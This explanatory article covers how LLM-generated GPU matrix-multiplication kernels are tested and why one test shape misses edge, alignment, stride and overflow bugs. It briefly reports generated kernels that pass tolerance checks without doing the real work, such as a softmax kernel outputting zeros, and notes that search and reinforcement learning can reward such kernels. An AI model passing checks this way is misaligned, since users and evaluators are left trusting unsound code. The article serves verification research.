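# Testing LLM-generated high-performance kernels across matrix sizes, and why one size misleads

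## What a kernel is and how one is tested

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a similar processor. A few such operations take up most of a neural network's running time. For this reason, the survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the speed and cost of an AI system often depend more on its kernels than on the peak speed of its hardware. Specialists used to write kernels by hand or leave the work to compilers, but language models now write them too. A test program usually judges the result by running the new kernel on arrays of one size, comparing the output with a trusted one, and measuring the time. Software that uses the kernel may call it with arrays of many other sizes.

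### Matrix multiplication on a GPU

Matrix multiplication underlies many of the layers in a neural network. It takes a matrix A with M rows and K columns and a matrix B with K rows and N columns, and produces C = AB, with M rows and N columns. Each element of C is a sum of K products:

C[i, j] = A[i, 1]·B[1, j] + A[i, 2]·B[2, j] + … + A[i, K]·B[K, j]

C has MN elements, and each takes K multiplications and K additions, so the whole product requires 2MNK operations, the count given in NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*. Together, M, N and K are the shape, or size, of the problem. When all three equal 1024, the product requires about 2.1 billion operations.

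A GPU spreads this work over threads, each of which is a single run through the kernel's code. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes launches of millions of threads that run the same code on different data. Threads are grouped into blocks of equal size. A GPU has tens or hundreds of multiprocessors, and all the threads of a block run on the same one, where they can exchange data. Different blocks may run in any order, so a block generally can't wait for another's results. Each thread uses its position in its block, and the block's position among the others, to compute which part of the output to produce.

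In the simplest matrix-multiplication kernel, each thread computes one element of C. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025), which introduced a widely used benchmark of 250 tasks, includes a model-written example with blocks of 16 by 16 threads, a loop over K inside each thread, and a check that the thread's row and column lie inside C. The check is needed when M or N is not a multiple of 16, because the last blocks then extend past the edge of the matrix.

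Such a kernel is slow mainly because of how it uses memory. Every thread can reach the GPU's global memory, which is large but slow. Each multiprocessor also has a small amount of its own fast memory: registers, which each belong to one thread, and shared memory, which NVIDIA's *Writing CUDA SIMT Kernels* likens to a scratchpad the programmer controls. In the simple kernel, each thread fetches a whole row of A and a whole column of B from global memory, 2K numbers in total, to compute one element.

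Faster kernels divide C into rectangular tiles and give each thread block one tile. The block steps along K, each time copying a small piece of A and a small piece of B into shared memory, where all its threads can use them. A block with a tile of 128 by 128 elements loads 2 × 128 × K numbers and produces 16,384 elements, which comes to K/64 numbers per element instead of 2K. This reduces memory traffic by a factor of 128, although on a real GPU automatic caches already save the simple kernel some of that traffic. The tiled code must also work out how many tiles cover C and handle any strip left over at the edge, both of which depend on the matrix size.

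### How language models write kernels

Ouyang and colleagues first gave each model one attempt at writing a faster replacement for a program in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. The prompt included one short example of the task. In early 2025, more than 70% of the kernels from models without a reasoning stage failed to run or gave wrong outputs. Single attempts have improved much since then. *KernelZero* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model writes a correct kernel on the first try for 75.8% of the benchmark's single-operation tasks and 69.6% of those that chain several operations. These kernels are written in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs.

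In repeated revision, the model gets feedback on each attempt. A program compiles and runs the kernel, then returns any error messages, the correctness result and the timings to the model, which tries again. Ouyang and colleagues found that after ten rounds of this, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 beat PyTorch on 72% of multi-operation tasks, up from 36%.

Evolutionary search works on a population of kernels. In *KernelFoundry* (2026), each round begins with a parent kernel. The system builds a prompt from the parent's code, feedback on earlier attempts and optimisation advice, and the model writes several variants. The system compiles, tests and times each variant, then files the kernels in an archive by the kind of optimisation they use, keeping only the best of each kind. A slow kernel built on an unusual idea can therefore stay in the archive long enough for a later round to improve it.

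Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. A training program converts test results and speeds into a reward, then adjusts the model to make kernels with high rewards more likely. Yu and colleagues describe several such systems, including CUDA Agent, which trains the model in an environment with automated checking and profiling. Search requires more computation for each new kernel, as *KernelZero* points out, whereas reinforcement learning does much of the computation up front. Many systems combine search and reinforcement learning.

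All of this requires an automatic judge, because a run of 100 samples on each of KernelBench's 250 tasks yields 25,000 kernels from one model, far more than any engineer will read. *KernelBench*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab web article that introduced the benchmark, points out that kernels suit automatic judging better than most code does, because a program can measure both correctness and speed by running them. If a fast but incorrect kernel passes, the error affects more than the scores, because an evolutionary search will derive new kernels from it and reinforcement learning will train the model to write more like it.

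### The acceptance test

Engineers compared kernels' outputs with trusted ones long before language models wrote kernels. NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Best Practices Guide* recommends doing this after every change to a program. KernelBench originally made the comparison as follows.

1. The program compiles the kernel, and rejects it if compilation fails.
2. It fills the input arrays with random numbers. The task fixes the shape of the arrays and their dtype, the number format (fp32 uses 32 bits per number; fp16 and bf16 use 16). Only the values are random.
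3. It runs the kernel on these inputs, and also runs the reference, a trusted and usually slower implementation. In KernelBench the reference is the original PyTorch code.
4. It compares the two outputs, element by element, within a tolerance.
5. It repeats this with new random values, for five draws in all. The kernel must pass every time.
6. It times both programs at the same shape, with three warm-up runs and then 100 timed ones, and takes the mean. The speedup is the baseline's time divided by the kernel's, so a kernel that takes 1 millisecond where PyTorch takes 2 has a speedup of 2.

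One KernelBench task multiplies matrices with M = N = 256 and K = 131,072. All five draws and all the timed runs use these dimensions.

The comparison in step 4 is a tolerance check. For each element, let x be the kernel's output and y the reference's. The kernel passes if, for every element,

|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol·|y|

This is the rule in PyTorch's *torch.allclose*, the function that most of these tests call. The absolute tolerance, atol, matters most when y is close to zero, and the relative tolerance, rtol, makes the allowance grow with the magnitude of y. PyTorch's defaults are strict, at 10⁻⁸ for atol and 10⁻⁵ for rtol. With these defaults, an output of 10,000 passes against a reference of 10,000.1 because the allowance is just over 0.1. An output of 10⁻⁷ fails against a reference of 10⁻⁸, although they differ by less than a ten-millionth. The whole array fails if any element fails.

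KernelBench originally set both its absolute and relative tolerances to 0.01, which allows an error of up to 1.01 when the correct value is 100. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab called this threshold generous and chose it to leave room for lower precision and different algorithms. The benchmark's newer code uses 0.0001 for fp32 and keeps 0.01 for the 16-bit formats, according to *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026).

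Even the tighter tolerances can let wrong outputs pass when the correct outputs are tiny. The same paper examined a KernelBench task on softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that sum to 1. The rows are so long that the largest correct output is about 0.000004, so an array of zeros passes. Two of the paper's generated kernels passed the tolerance check this way without computing softmax. A sensible tolerance therefore depends on the size of the arrays as well as their dtype.

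### Why the outputs need not match exactly

A stricter test could require the two outputs to match bit for bit, but it would reject many correct kernels. Computers store fractional numbers in floating-point formats such as fp32, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The processor therefore rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. *CertiSum* (2026) gives the standard formula for the computed sum of a and b as (a + b)(1 + δ), where δ is an error no larger than a small constant u, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for fp32.

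These roundings can add up differently when the order of the operations changes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears when the processor rounds the first sum. If the two large numbers cancel first, as in 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰), the answer is 0.1.

Each element of C is a sum of K products, and kernels differ in how they add them up. The simple kernel adds them from first to last. Others keep several running totals or use split-K, in which different thread blocks add up different stretches of K and the kernel then combines their subtotals. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, contains many kernels and picks among them by the shape of the problem and the GPU model. The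 order of addition can therefore change with the shape even when the program calls the same library function.

Thinking Machines Lab showed this with two short experiments. It multiplied the same pair of matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. Then it changed only M, multiplying one row by B first alone and then as part of a matrix with 2,048 rows. The mathematical answer for that row is the same either way, but the two results differed by as much as 1,669, in sums of 4,096 products, each up to a million in magnitude.

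PyTorch's output is thus one of several legitimate rounded answers, and the test has to accept the others too. The tolerance is hard to set. If it is too tight, the test fails correct kernels (false rejects), and if it is too loose, the test passes wrong ones (false accepts), because the formula cannot distinguish a small bug from rounding error due to an unlucky order of addition.

### Three claims behind one pass

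Suppose a kernel passes this test at M = N = K = 1024 and runs twice as fast as PyTorch. People often take the result to support three separate claims:

- The kernel is correct at 1024.
- It is correct across its declared domain, meaning all the shapes, dtypes and memory layouts for which its author says it works.
- It is fast across that domain.

Tests on random inputs give fairly good evidence of whether a kernel is correct at the tested shape. Ouyang and colleagues checked 100 generated kernels with five random inputs and again with 100. Fifty passed every time, and 19 produced wrong values every time. The other 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned an array of the wrong shape. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others, so five inputs caught as much as 100 did. But random draws of ordinary numbers leave out special values. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU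 Kernels* (2026) warns of kernels that pass such a test but return an ordinary number where the right answer is infinity or NaN, the code for an undefined result.

Testing more random values at one shape doesn't show that a kernel is correct at other shapes. A new shape can make the kernel run instructions that no choice of values would trigger at 1024, such as those for a leftover strip at the edge. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) lists mistakes in edge handling, off-by-one errors in sums, and assumptions about block size as bugs that pass at one shape and fail at another. If M, N and K may each take any value from 1 to 4,096, there are about 69 billion shapes, and the test has tried one. For every other input, correctness "is assumed" (*LARK*, 2026).

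KernelBench deliberately checks correctness only at the stated shapes and does not claim more. Its goal is to produce specialised kernels with little effort, and such kernels can give up generality for speed. A kernel declared for only one shape is correct across its domain if it is correct at that shape, at least for the tested dtype and layout. The test is no longer sufficient when someone checks a kernel on a narrow set of declared shapes and then uses it on a wider one.

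Speed must be tested separately from correctness, because a kernel can be correct at every shape but fast at only a few. Ouyang and colleagues note that the best design depends on the size and dtype of the arrays. With 128 by 128 tiles, an 8,192 by 8,192 C is divided into 4,096 tiles, while a 256 by 256 C is divided into only four. NVIDIA's A100 GPU has 108 multiprocessors, so with one thread block per tile, at least 104 of them would be idle for the smaller matrix. The baseline also changes with shape. A speedup of 2 at size 1,024 is measured against the kernel cuBLAS selects for that size, and cuBLAS may select a different kernel for another size.

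## A matrix-multiplication kernel that is right at size 1024 and wrong at 1000

The kernel below multiplies matrices in tiles of 32 by 32. Rows and columns are numbered from zero. Each matrix is stored in memory one row after another, so element (i, j) of C is at position i·N + j. The sign "/" means whole-number division, which drops any remainder.

```
start (M/32) × (N/32) blocks, each of 32 × 32 threads

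thread (r, c) of block (p, q):
    i = 32·p + r                          row of C
    j = 32·q + c                          column of C
    total = 0
    for t = 0 to K/32 − 1:
        As[r, c] = A[i·K + 32·t + c]      copy to shared memory
        Bs[r, c] = B[(32·t + r)·N + j]
        wait for all threads of the block
        for k = 0 to 31:
            total = total + As[r, k] · Bs[k, c]
        wait for all threads of the block
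    C[i·N + j] = total
```

At M = N = K = 1024, the program starts 1,024 blocks of 1,024 threads, one thread for each element of C. The thread for row 70, column 5, for example, is thread (6, 5) of block (2, 0). In each of 32 steps, its block copies a 32 by 32 piece of A and another of B into shared memory, with every thread fetching one number from each. Thread (6, 5) then adds 32 products to its total. After the last step, the total includes all 1,024 products, and the thread writes it to position 70·1024 + 5.

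The last tiles cover rows and columns 992 to 1023, so no thread falls outside C. The code has no bounds checks, but every check would succeed at this size, so adding them would not change the output for any values in A and B.

### Too few tiles, or too many

When M = N = K = 1000, dividing by 32 gives 31.25, which integer division rounds down to 31. The blocks cover 992 rows and 992 columns, so no thread writes the last eight rows or the last eight columns. That leaves 1,000,000 − 992² = 15,936 outputs unwritten.

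The contents of those places depend on what the memory held before. The tutorial *Matrix Multiplication* for Triton, a Python-based language for GPU kernels, allocates the output with PyTorch's `torch.empty`, which doesn't clear the memory, and many programs do the same. The unwritten strip then holds values left over from earlier work, which can even be correct if another kernel has just computed the same product in the same memory.

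This error occurs in generated code. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Omokage*, had AI agents port 30 C programs to CUDA, then had another agent look for bugs in the solutions that passed. One solution launched too few thread blocks for a problem of 2,000 by 1,501.

The obvious repair is to round the number of tiles up to 32 in each direction. The blocks then cover 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, which is 24 too many of each. Without a bounds check, the extra threads also write to memory. For example, the thread for row 5, column 1003 writes to position 5·1000 + 1003 = 6003, which belongs to row 6, column 3. In total, 23,976 stray writes land in the next row.

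Each of those places also gets a correct value from its own thread. Blocks may run in any order, so either write can come last, and the output can change from run to run. The wrong value also looks plausible, because the stray thread reads B with the same shifted positions. It multiplies a real row of A by numbers that mostly come from a real column of B, shifted by one row.

The other stray writes go past the end of C. They come from the overhang of row 999 and all of rows 1000 to 1023, and they overwrite the next 24,024 numbers in memory, about 96 kilobytes in fp32.

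If M is 1000 and N and K are still 1024, every stray write goes past the end of C. C is then entirely correct, so a tolerance check passes even though the kernel has overwritten other data. Testing M = 1000 alone would therefore miss the defect unless the test also inspected the memory after C.

### The tail along K

An error along K affects every element of C, not only those at the edges. Suppose the kernel handles M and N correctly but rounds the number of steps along K up to 32. Each thread then adds 1,024 products instead of 1,000.

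For the 24 extra products, the kernel reads past the end of a row of A, which gives it the first 24 numbers of the next row. It multiplies them by "rows" 1000 to 1023 of B, which lie beyond the end of that array. The result depends on what is there:

- If that memory holds zeros, the extra products are zero and the output is correct.
- If it holds NaN, the output is NaN.
- If it holds ordinary data, the sums are off by a moderate amount. With independent values of mean 0 and variance 1 throughout, the error is typically about √24 ≈ 4.9, in sums whose own typical size is √1000 ≈ 32.

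Rounding down leaves out the last eight products instead. This error doesn't depend on neighbouring memory, but a loose tolerance can hide it. If K is 4,104, which is 128 full tiles plus eight elements, and the inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the correct sums are around 1,026. With atol and rtol both at 0.01, the test allows an error of about 10.3. The eight missing products add up to at most 8, so the kernel passes even though K isn't a multiple of the tile size. With both tolerances at 0.0001, the allowance would be about 0.1 and the kernel would fail.

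### Why the program keeps running

A GPU reports an invalid access to global memory when no memory is mapped at the address. It doesn't check whether the address is inside the intended array. PyTorch reserves large stretches of GPU memory and divides them among its arrays, so an address slightly past the end of C often belongs to another array or to unused space. The access then succeeds, and any damage may appear later in an unrelated calculation.

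Reads past the end of a shared-memory array can also go unnoticed. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, found this while checking a model-written convolution kernel. They had 64 threads read a shared array of 48 elements. The 16 reads beyond the end returned zeros, and the program ran without an error on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA's own memory checker, Compute Sanitizer, can miss such reads. The code gave correct results because it used only the first 48 values, but nothing guarantees that the extra reads will be harmless on future hardware.

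Zhang and colleagues also found out-of-bounds reads in some solutions, but they noted the bugs and let the solutions pass because the outputs were correct. That is reasonable for scoring outputs on one machine, but a pass is weak evidence that the kernel is safe to use inside a larger program.

### Bounds checks, and how they go wrong

The usual remedy is to round the number of tiles up and check each access. NVIDIA's *Predication*, part of the documentation for its CUTLASS library of kernel components, explains the method with 1,000 elements in tiles of 128. The kernel doesn't treat the last tile as a special tile of 104 elements. It works on eight full tiles, as if there were 1,024 elements, and skips any access whose coordinate is outside the original array. In the kernel above, after rounding up all three divisions, the checks look like this:

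```
As[r, c] = A[…]  if i < M and 32·t + c < K,  otherwise 0
Bs[r, c] = B[…]  if 32·t + r < K and j < N,  otherwise 0
…
if i < M and j < N:  C[i·N + j] = total
```

Padding with zeros makes the extra products along K zero, so they don't change the sum. Both arrays need the zeros, because a zero in one multiplied by infinity or NaN in the other gives NaN. Zero isn't a safe filler for every operation. In a softmax, each padded zero would add e⁰ = 1 to the denominator.

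The kernel has to check row i against M and column j against N separately. If it checks only that i·N + j is less than M·N, it prevents writes past the end of C, but 23,976 stray writes still land in the next row.

Another mistake is to make threads outside C quit at the start. They have no output to compute, but the block needs them to copy data. In the last row of tiles at size 1000, only eight rows of threads lie inside C. If the other 24 rows quit, they never fill their rows of Bs, and the remaining threads multiply by whatever was already in shared memory. The same happens to As in the last column of tiles. The barrier doesn't prevent this, because threads wait there until the others "arrive or exit", as Driscoll and colleagues describe it. The affected outputs are the same 15,936 that rounding down would leave unwritten.

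Triton's tutorial kernel handles the edges differently. It fills the tail along K with zeros, but for M and N it wraps the row and column indices around, so the extra reads fetch valid but irrelevant values. A check on the final write discards those results. The tutorial tests the kernel only on 512 by 512 matrices. Every tile size it offers divides 512, so the test would still pass if someone deleted the checks. The tutorial's benchmark covers sizes from 256 to 4,096, all multiples of 128, but it measures only speed.

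Faster kernels are designed to spend less time on checks. According to NVIDIA, a CUTLASS tile iterator visits the partly filled tile first and can then go through the full tiles without recomputing its checks. This design has separate code for the partial tile, and a test at 1024 doesn't show how that code handles missing elements.

### Alignment

Kernels often fetch several numbers with one instruction. A 16-byte load fetches four fp32 values or eight fp16 values, and its address must be a multiple of 16. NVIDIA's *CUDA Pro Tip* recommends these wide loads because they reduce the number of instructions and use memory bandwidth better. In CUDA C++, the programmer gets them by casting a pointer to single values to a pointer to groups of values. The code compiles even if the address is not a multiple of 16.

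If A starts at an address divisible by 16, all its rows do too only when K is divisible by 4, because each fp32 value takes 4 bytes and row i starts 4·K·i bytes after the start of A. With K = 1000, row 1 starts at byte 4,000, which is 16 × 250. With K = 1001, it starts at byte 4,004, and three of every four rows are misaligned. On current GPUs, a misaligned wide load usually stops the kernel with an error.

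In fp16 each value takes 2 bytes, so K must be divisible by 8 for every row of A to start at a multiple of 16 bytes. Size 1000 still works, but at 1004, row 1 starts at byte 2,008, which is not a multiple of 16, and the load fails. Testing at 1000 therefore reveals no alignment error in either format, even though it exposed all the missing bounds checks. The same conditions apply to N for B, whose rows have N elements.

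NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication guide gives the same multiples for Tensor Cores, the GPU's dedicated matrix units. Only the dimension whose elements are adjacent in memory has to satisfy them. Before version 11.0, cuBLAS could not use Tensor Cores at other sizes. Later versions can, but less efficiently. A generated kernel may also have a fast path for aligned sizes and a slower path for the rest. Sizes 1000 and 1024 would then both test only the fast path.

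Alignment also depends on where an array starts in memory. NVIDIA explains that the CUDA driver starts each new array at a multiple of 256 bytes, so a test that allocates fresh inputs always begins with a well-aligned address. Real programs often pass a slice of a larger array. If an fp32 slice starts one element in, its address is 4 bytes past a multiple of 256, and the first wide load is misaligned whether the matrix size is 1024 or 1001.

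Arrays packed into shared memory can go wrong in a similar way. NVIDIA gives the example of a block of 2-byte numbers followed by a block of 4-byte numbers. If the first block has 128 elements, the second starts at byte 256 and is correctly aligned. If the first has 127, the second starts at byte 254 and is misaligned, because 254 is not a multiple of 4. The alignment of the second block can therefore depend on the matrix size when the length of the first block does.

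Wide loads also leave their own remainder, which is up to three elements when each load takes four. The *CUDA Pro Tip* has an example that copies an array of N numbers four at a time and assigns any leftovers to thread N/4, rounded down. It uses blocks of 256 threads and starts just enough blocks to cover the N/4 groups. At N = 1001 there are 250 groups, and thread 250 copies the last element. At N = 1025 there are 256 groups, so the program starts one block, with threads numbered 0 to 255. Thread 256 doesn't exist, so the last element is never copied. The published code has the same fault at 1026 and 1027, but at 1028 a second block starts and the copy is complete.

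The code in that example copies correctly at 1000, 1001 and 1024, so a test needs more than one awkward size to find the fault. It also shows that people make these mistakes in short, carefully explained code.

### Row lengths and strides

The kernel above uses K as the row length of A and N as the row length of B. If it used K for both, the line that reads B would be wrong, but the kernel would still work at 1024, 1000 and every other square size. It would fail only when N and K differ, so a test that uses only square matrices can't detect this kind of mistake.

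The distance in memory between the starts of consecutive rows may also differ from the number of columns. PyTorch records a stride for each dimension of an array, which is the distance in memory between adjacent elements along that dimension. If a 1000 by 1000 matrix is a slice of the first 1,000 columns of a 1000 by 1024 matrix, each row starts 1,024 elements after the previous one. A kernel that steps by 1,000 reads the first row correctly, then falls 24 elements further behind with each row.

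Transposing a matrix in PyTorch leaves the numbers where they are in memory and swaps the two strides. If the kernel above receives a transposed square B, it ignores the strides and reads the original matrix, so it computes A·Bᵀ instead of A·B. All accesses stay within bounds, and the output has the right shape. The error also occurs at size 1024, but a test with freshly allocated inputs never triggers it.

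There are several correct ways to handle this. The kernel can take strides as arguments and compute the position of element (i, j) as i times one stride plus j times the other, as Triton's does. The surrounding code can first copy the input into ordinary row order, which takes extra time, or it can reject other layouts. Triton's wrapper rejects an A that isn't stored contiguously. It passes B's strides to the kernel, and the tutorial's test of 8-bit inputs uses a transposed B, so that layout is at least tested at 512 by 512.

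The bounds checks in NVIDIA's *Predication* compare logical coordinates with the matrix's shape, not its strides, so the same checks work for a transposed or sliced array. They don't correct a wrong address within the bounds.

### Very small sizes

At M = 1, the version that rounds down computes 1/32 = 0 and tries to launch a grid with no blocks. CUDA rejects the launch, but a program that doesn't check for launch errors continues with an output that no kernel has written. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of failure at dimension 1 in generated code that had passed their automatic checks. They also describe an agent whose benchmark timed a launch that had silently failed.

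Rounding up fixes this for M = 1 but not for M = 0, since zero rows still need zero blocks. An empty batch can produce such a call, and PyTorch returns an empty array. When K = 0, an M by 0 matrix times a 0 by N matrix gives an M by N matrix of zeros. The kernel above handles this correctly because its loop never runs and it writes the initial total of zero. But a wrapper that returns early whenever any dimension is 0 leaves that output uninitialised.

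A small K can also cause errors in pipelined kernels, which fetch later tiles while working on the current one to avoid waiting for global memory. Triton's tutorial configurations for NVIDIA GPUs use three to five pipeline stages and tiles of 32 to 128 along K. Suppose a hand-written kernel has four stages, tiles of 32, and a preparation step that always loads the first three tiles. With K = 64 there are only two tiles, so the third load reads past the end of the data, and the sums are wrong if the main loop uses that data. K = 1000 and K = 1024 both give 32 tiles, so testing at either size misses the defect.

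In an example in NVIDIA's CUTLASS documentation, the first loads, before the main loop, check for the tail along K. Tests must include values of K shorter than the pipeline to find out whether a generated kernel does the same.

### Very large sizes

Many kernels compute element positions with 32-bit signed integers, whose largest value is 2,147,483,647. A 46,340 by 46,340 matrix has 2,147,395,600 elements, so every position fits. A 46,341 by 46,341 matrix has 2,147,488,281 elements, and the last 4,633 positions don't fit. In typical compiled code, those positions wrap around to large negative numbers.

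In fp32 the wrapped positions lie about 8.6 gigabytes before the start of C. The GPU reports an error if nothing is mapped there. But B is also about 8.6 gigabytes at this size, so if it comes directly before C in memory, the stray writes land near the start of B and change the input.

A kernel that counts bytes in 32 bits fails sooner. For fp32 the largest safe square matrix is then 23,170 by 23,170.

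Three fp32 matrices of 46,341 by 46,341 need about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a data-centre GPU but is large for a routine test. Rectangular matrices reach the limit with less extreme dimensions. For example, a language model's output layer produces 2.46 billion numbers when it scores 150,000 vocabulary entries for each of 16,384 positions in a text. Zhang and colleagues told their reviewing agent to ignore dimensions near the limit of a 32-bit integer, but overflow can occur when every dimension is far below that limit, because the kernel multiplies two of them.

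### Which sizes hide which defects

The table assumes tiles of 32 by 32, and fresh arrays in ordinary row order unless it states otherwise.

| Defect | Sizes that hide it | Sizes that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tiles rounded down | M and N divisible by 32 | M or N = 1000; at M = 1 no block runs |
| Number of tiles rounded up, no check on writes | M and N divisible by 32 | N = 1000; with only M = 1000, damage lies outside C |
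| Extra products along K | K divisible by 32 | K = 1000, unless the memory after B holds zeros |
| Missing products along K | K divisible by 32 | K = 1000; at K = 4,104 a loose tolerance can hide it |
| Threads outside C quit before copying | M and N divisible by 32 | M or N = 1000 |
| 16-byte loads from A in fp32 | K divisible by 4, including 1000 | K = 1001 |
| 16-byte loads from A in fp16 | K divisible by 8, including 1000 | K = 1004 |
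| 16-byte loads from a slice | Every aligned size, if the array is fresh | Any size, if the slice starts one element in |
| No thread for the leftovers (four-wide copy) | N = 1000, 1001, 1024 | N = 1025, 1026, 1027 |
| K used as the row length of B | Every square size | Any shape where N and K differ |
| Strides ignored | Every size, if the arrays are contiguous | 1024 with a transposed B; 1000 columns cut from 1,024 |
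| Empty inputs not handled | Every size from 1 up | M, N or K = 0 |
| Three K tiles always loaded in advance | K above 64 | K of 64 or less |
| 32-bit positions | 46,340 × 46,340 | 46,341 × 46,341 |

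## How a kernel's speed changes with matrix size

Even a kernel with none of the defects in the table above can be fast at one size and slow at the next, and its baseline's time changes with size differently. A speedup of 2 at size 1024 is therefore weak evidence about the speedup at 1000, and even weaker evidence about the speedup at 64 or 8192.

### Tiles and rounds

On a GPU with 132 multiprocessors, such as NVIDIA's H100 NVL, a kernel might give each multiprocessor one 128 by 128 tile of the output at a time. An output of 1,408 by 1,536 then has 11 × 12 = 132 tiles, which all run at once in a single round (engineers usually call it a wave). Adding one row increases the work by only 0.07%, but it raises the tile count to 12 × 12 = 144. The extra 12 tiles need a second round, which leaves 120 multiprocessors idle and nearly doubles the running time.

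The share of the GPU's capacity that goes to tiles is

tiles / (⌈tiles/P⌉ · P)

where P is the number of multiprocessors and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This gives 132/132 = 100% at 1,408 rows and 144/264, about 55%, at 1,409. The second figure still flatters the kernel, because each of the 12 new tiles contains one row of real output and 127 rows of padding. Counting only real outputs gives 50%.

The formula assumes that every tile takes the same time, that each multiprocessor runs one block at a time, that nothing else is using the GPU, and that no two multiprocessors share a tile. If each multiprocessor can run two blocks at once, P should be the total number of blocks the GPU can run at once instead of the number of multiprocessors.

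NVIDIA measured the effect on an A100, which has 108 multiprocessors, using a function that always used 256 by 128 tiles. At M = 2304 and N = 1536, there were exactly 108 tiles. Raising N by 8 increased the number of tiles to 117 and roughly doubled the time.

A jump like this in the kernel's time directly lowers its speedup. Suppose the kernel in the example is 10% faster than its baseline at 1,408 rows. If the baseline divides the work differently and takes almost the same time at 1,409 rows, the speedup drops from 1.1 to about 0.55.

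Some kernels avoid the problem by splitting some tiles into pieces. *Stream-K* (2023) divides the work evenly among the multiprocessors, so several may contribute to one tile and must then combine their sums. *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026) describes a related method for a different operation. With 160 tiles on 152 multiprocessors, an ordinary schedule takes two full rounds to do 1.05 rounds of work. The improved schedule runs 152 whole tiles and splits the other eight into pieces to keep more of the GPU busy.

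Losses of this kind also occur in working systems. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) profiled language models on an H100 and used the same formula. During text generation, one layer of Llama-3-8B launched 96 blocks and left 36 multiprocessors idle, while the corresponding layer of Qwen3-14B launched 132 blocks, one for each multiprocessor. Incomplete rounds wasted between 0.2% and 19.5% of capacity, depending on the stage of inference.

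Rounds explain only part of the variation. In *From Roofline to Ruggedness*, Chatterjee (2026) timed matrix multiplication on an Intel GPU at 32,768 sizes, with M, N and K each going from 128 to 4,096 in steps of 128. Throughput, the number of operations per second, could differ by 30% between neighbouring sizes. Repeated runs at one size varied by only about 0.1%, so the jumps weren't noise. The square product with M = N = 4,096 reached 97 trillion operations per second, while a smaller one, 3,840 by 2,048, reached 111 trillion. With 256 by 256 tiles on the GPU's 20 cores, the formula gives 98.5% for the square and 100% for the rectangle, which explains little of the gap. Chatterjee identifies contention for memory as one of the other causes.

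### Arithmetic, memory and launches

A processor has to fetch numbers as well as multiply them, and the balance between the two depends on the shape. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory. If the kernel reads A and B once and writes C once, in a 16-bit format with two bytes per number, it is

2MNK / 2(MK + KN + MN) = MNK / (MK + KN + MN)

A square product of size n performs n/3 operations per byte, or about 1,365 at n = 4096. For M = 1 with N = K = 4096, the ratio is just under 1 because the kernel uses each element of B only once.

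The H100 that Siavashi and colleagues used can perform 835 trillion 16-bit operations and move 3.9 trillion bytes per second, or about 214 operations per byte. Arithmetic limits the speed of a product that needs more operations per byte than that, and memory bandwidth limits one that needs fewer. At those peak rates, the square product needs at least 165 microseconds for arithmetic and 26 microseconds to move its data. The product with M = 1 needs 0.04 microseconds for arithmetic and 8.6 microseconds to move its data. A kernel that is better at supplying data to the Tensor Cores can therefore be much faster on the square product but no faster on the product with M = 1.

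The comparison also depends on the cache, which on the same GPU holds 60 megabytes and is shared by all the multiprocessors. At N = K = 4,096, B occupies 34 megabytes, so a benchmark that repeatedly times the same inputs may read B from the cache after the first run. At 8,192, B occupies 134 megabytes and does not fit. In a real model, the weights of other layers may displace B from the cache between calls, so even at 4,096 the kernel may run more slowly than the benchmark measured.

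At small sizes, launching the kernel takes most of the time. Siavashi and colleagues allow 5 microseconds for each launch, about a thousand times as long as the H100 needs for the arithmetic of a 128 by 128 by 128 product. In Chatterjee's sweep, 17% of the sizes were so small that launching took longer than computing.

At small matrix sizes, a kernel that saves a launch can be faster overall even if it computes more slowly. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) compared a baseline of two kernels, a matrix multiplication and the operation after it, with one kernel that did both. On average, launches made up 82% of the baseline's time, and the combined kernel spent 1.8 times as long computing. Because the combined kernel halves the launch time, these averages imply that it takes 41% + 1.8 × 18%, or about 73%, of the baseline's time. If launches were only 5% of the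 baseline's time, as they might be for large matrices, the same ratios would make the combined kernel take about 1.7 times as long as the baseline.

Kernels written by a 7-billion-parameter model in *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026) show a similar contrast. On 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, where arithmetic limits speed, the correct kernels matched PyTorch only by calling PyTorch's own multiplication routine. The best speedup, 1.23 times, came on a product with a small inner dimension (K), where launch overhead and idle hardware slow cuBLAS down.

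### The baseline changes too

cuBLAS needs different kernels for different shapes partly because large tiles reuse more data, while small tiles produce more blocks to spread over the GPU. NVIDIA lists common tile sizes from 256 by 128, the most efficient, down to 64 by 64.

The library chooses a kernel with a heuristic, which is fast but doesn't always pick the best one. NVIDIA trained a recommender to make this choice, and the kernels it chose averaged 93% (geometric mean) of the speed of the best kernel in the library. Timing the candidates at each size gives better results but takes time in advance. AMD's *Customizing Kernels with hipBLASLt TensileLite GEMM Tuning* describes a tool that generates new kernels for the sizes a user specifies. On the Intel GPU, Chatterjee chose among six tile sizes and padded or split matrix products with awkward sizes, which raised mean throughput by 30%.

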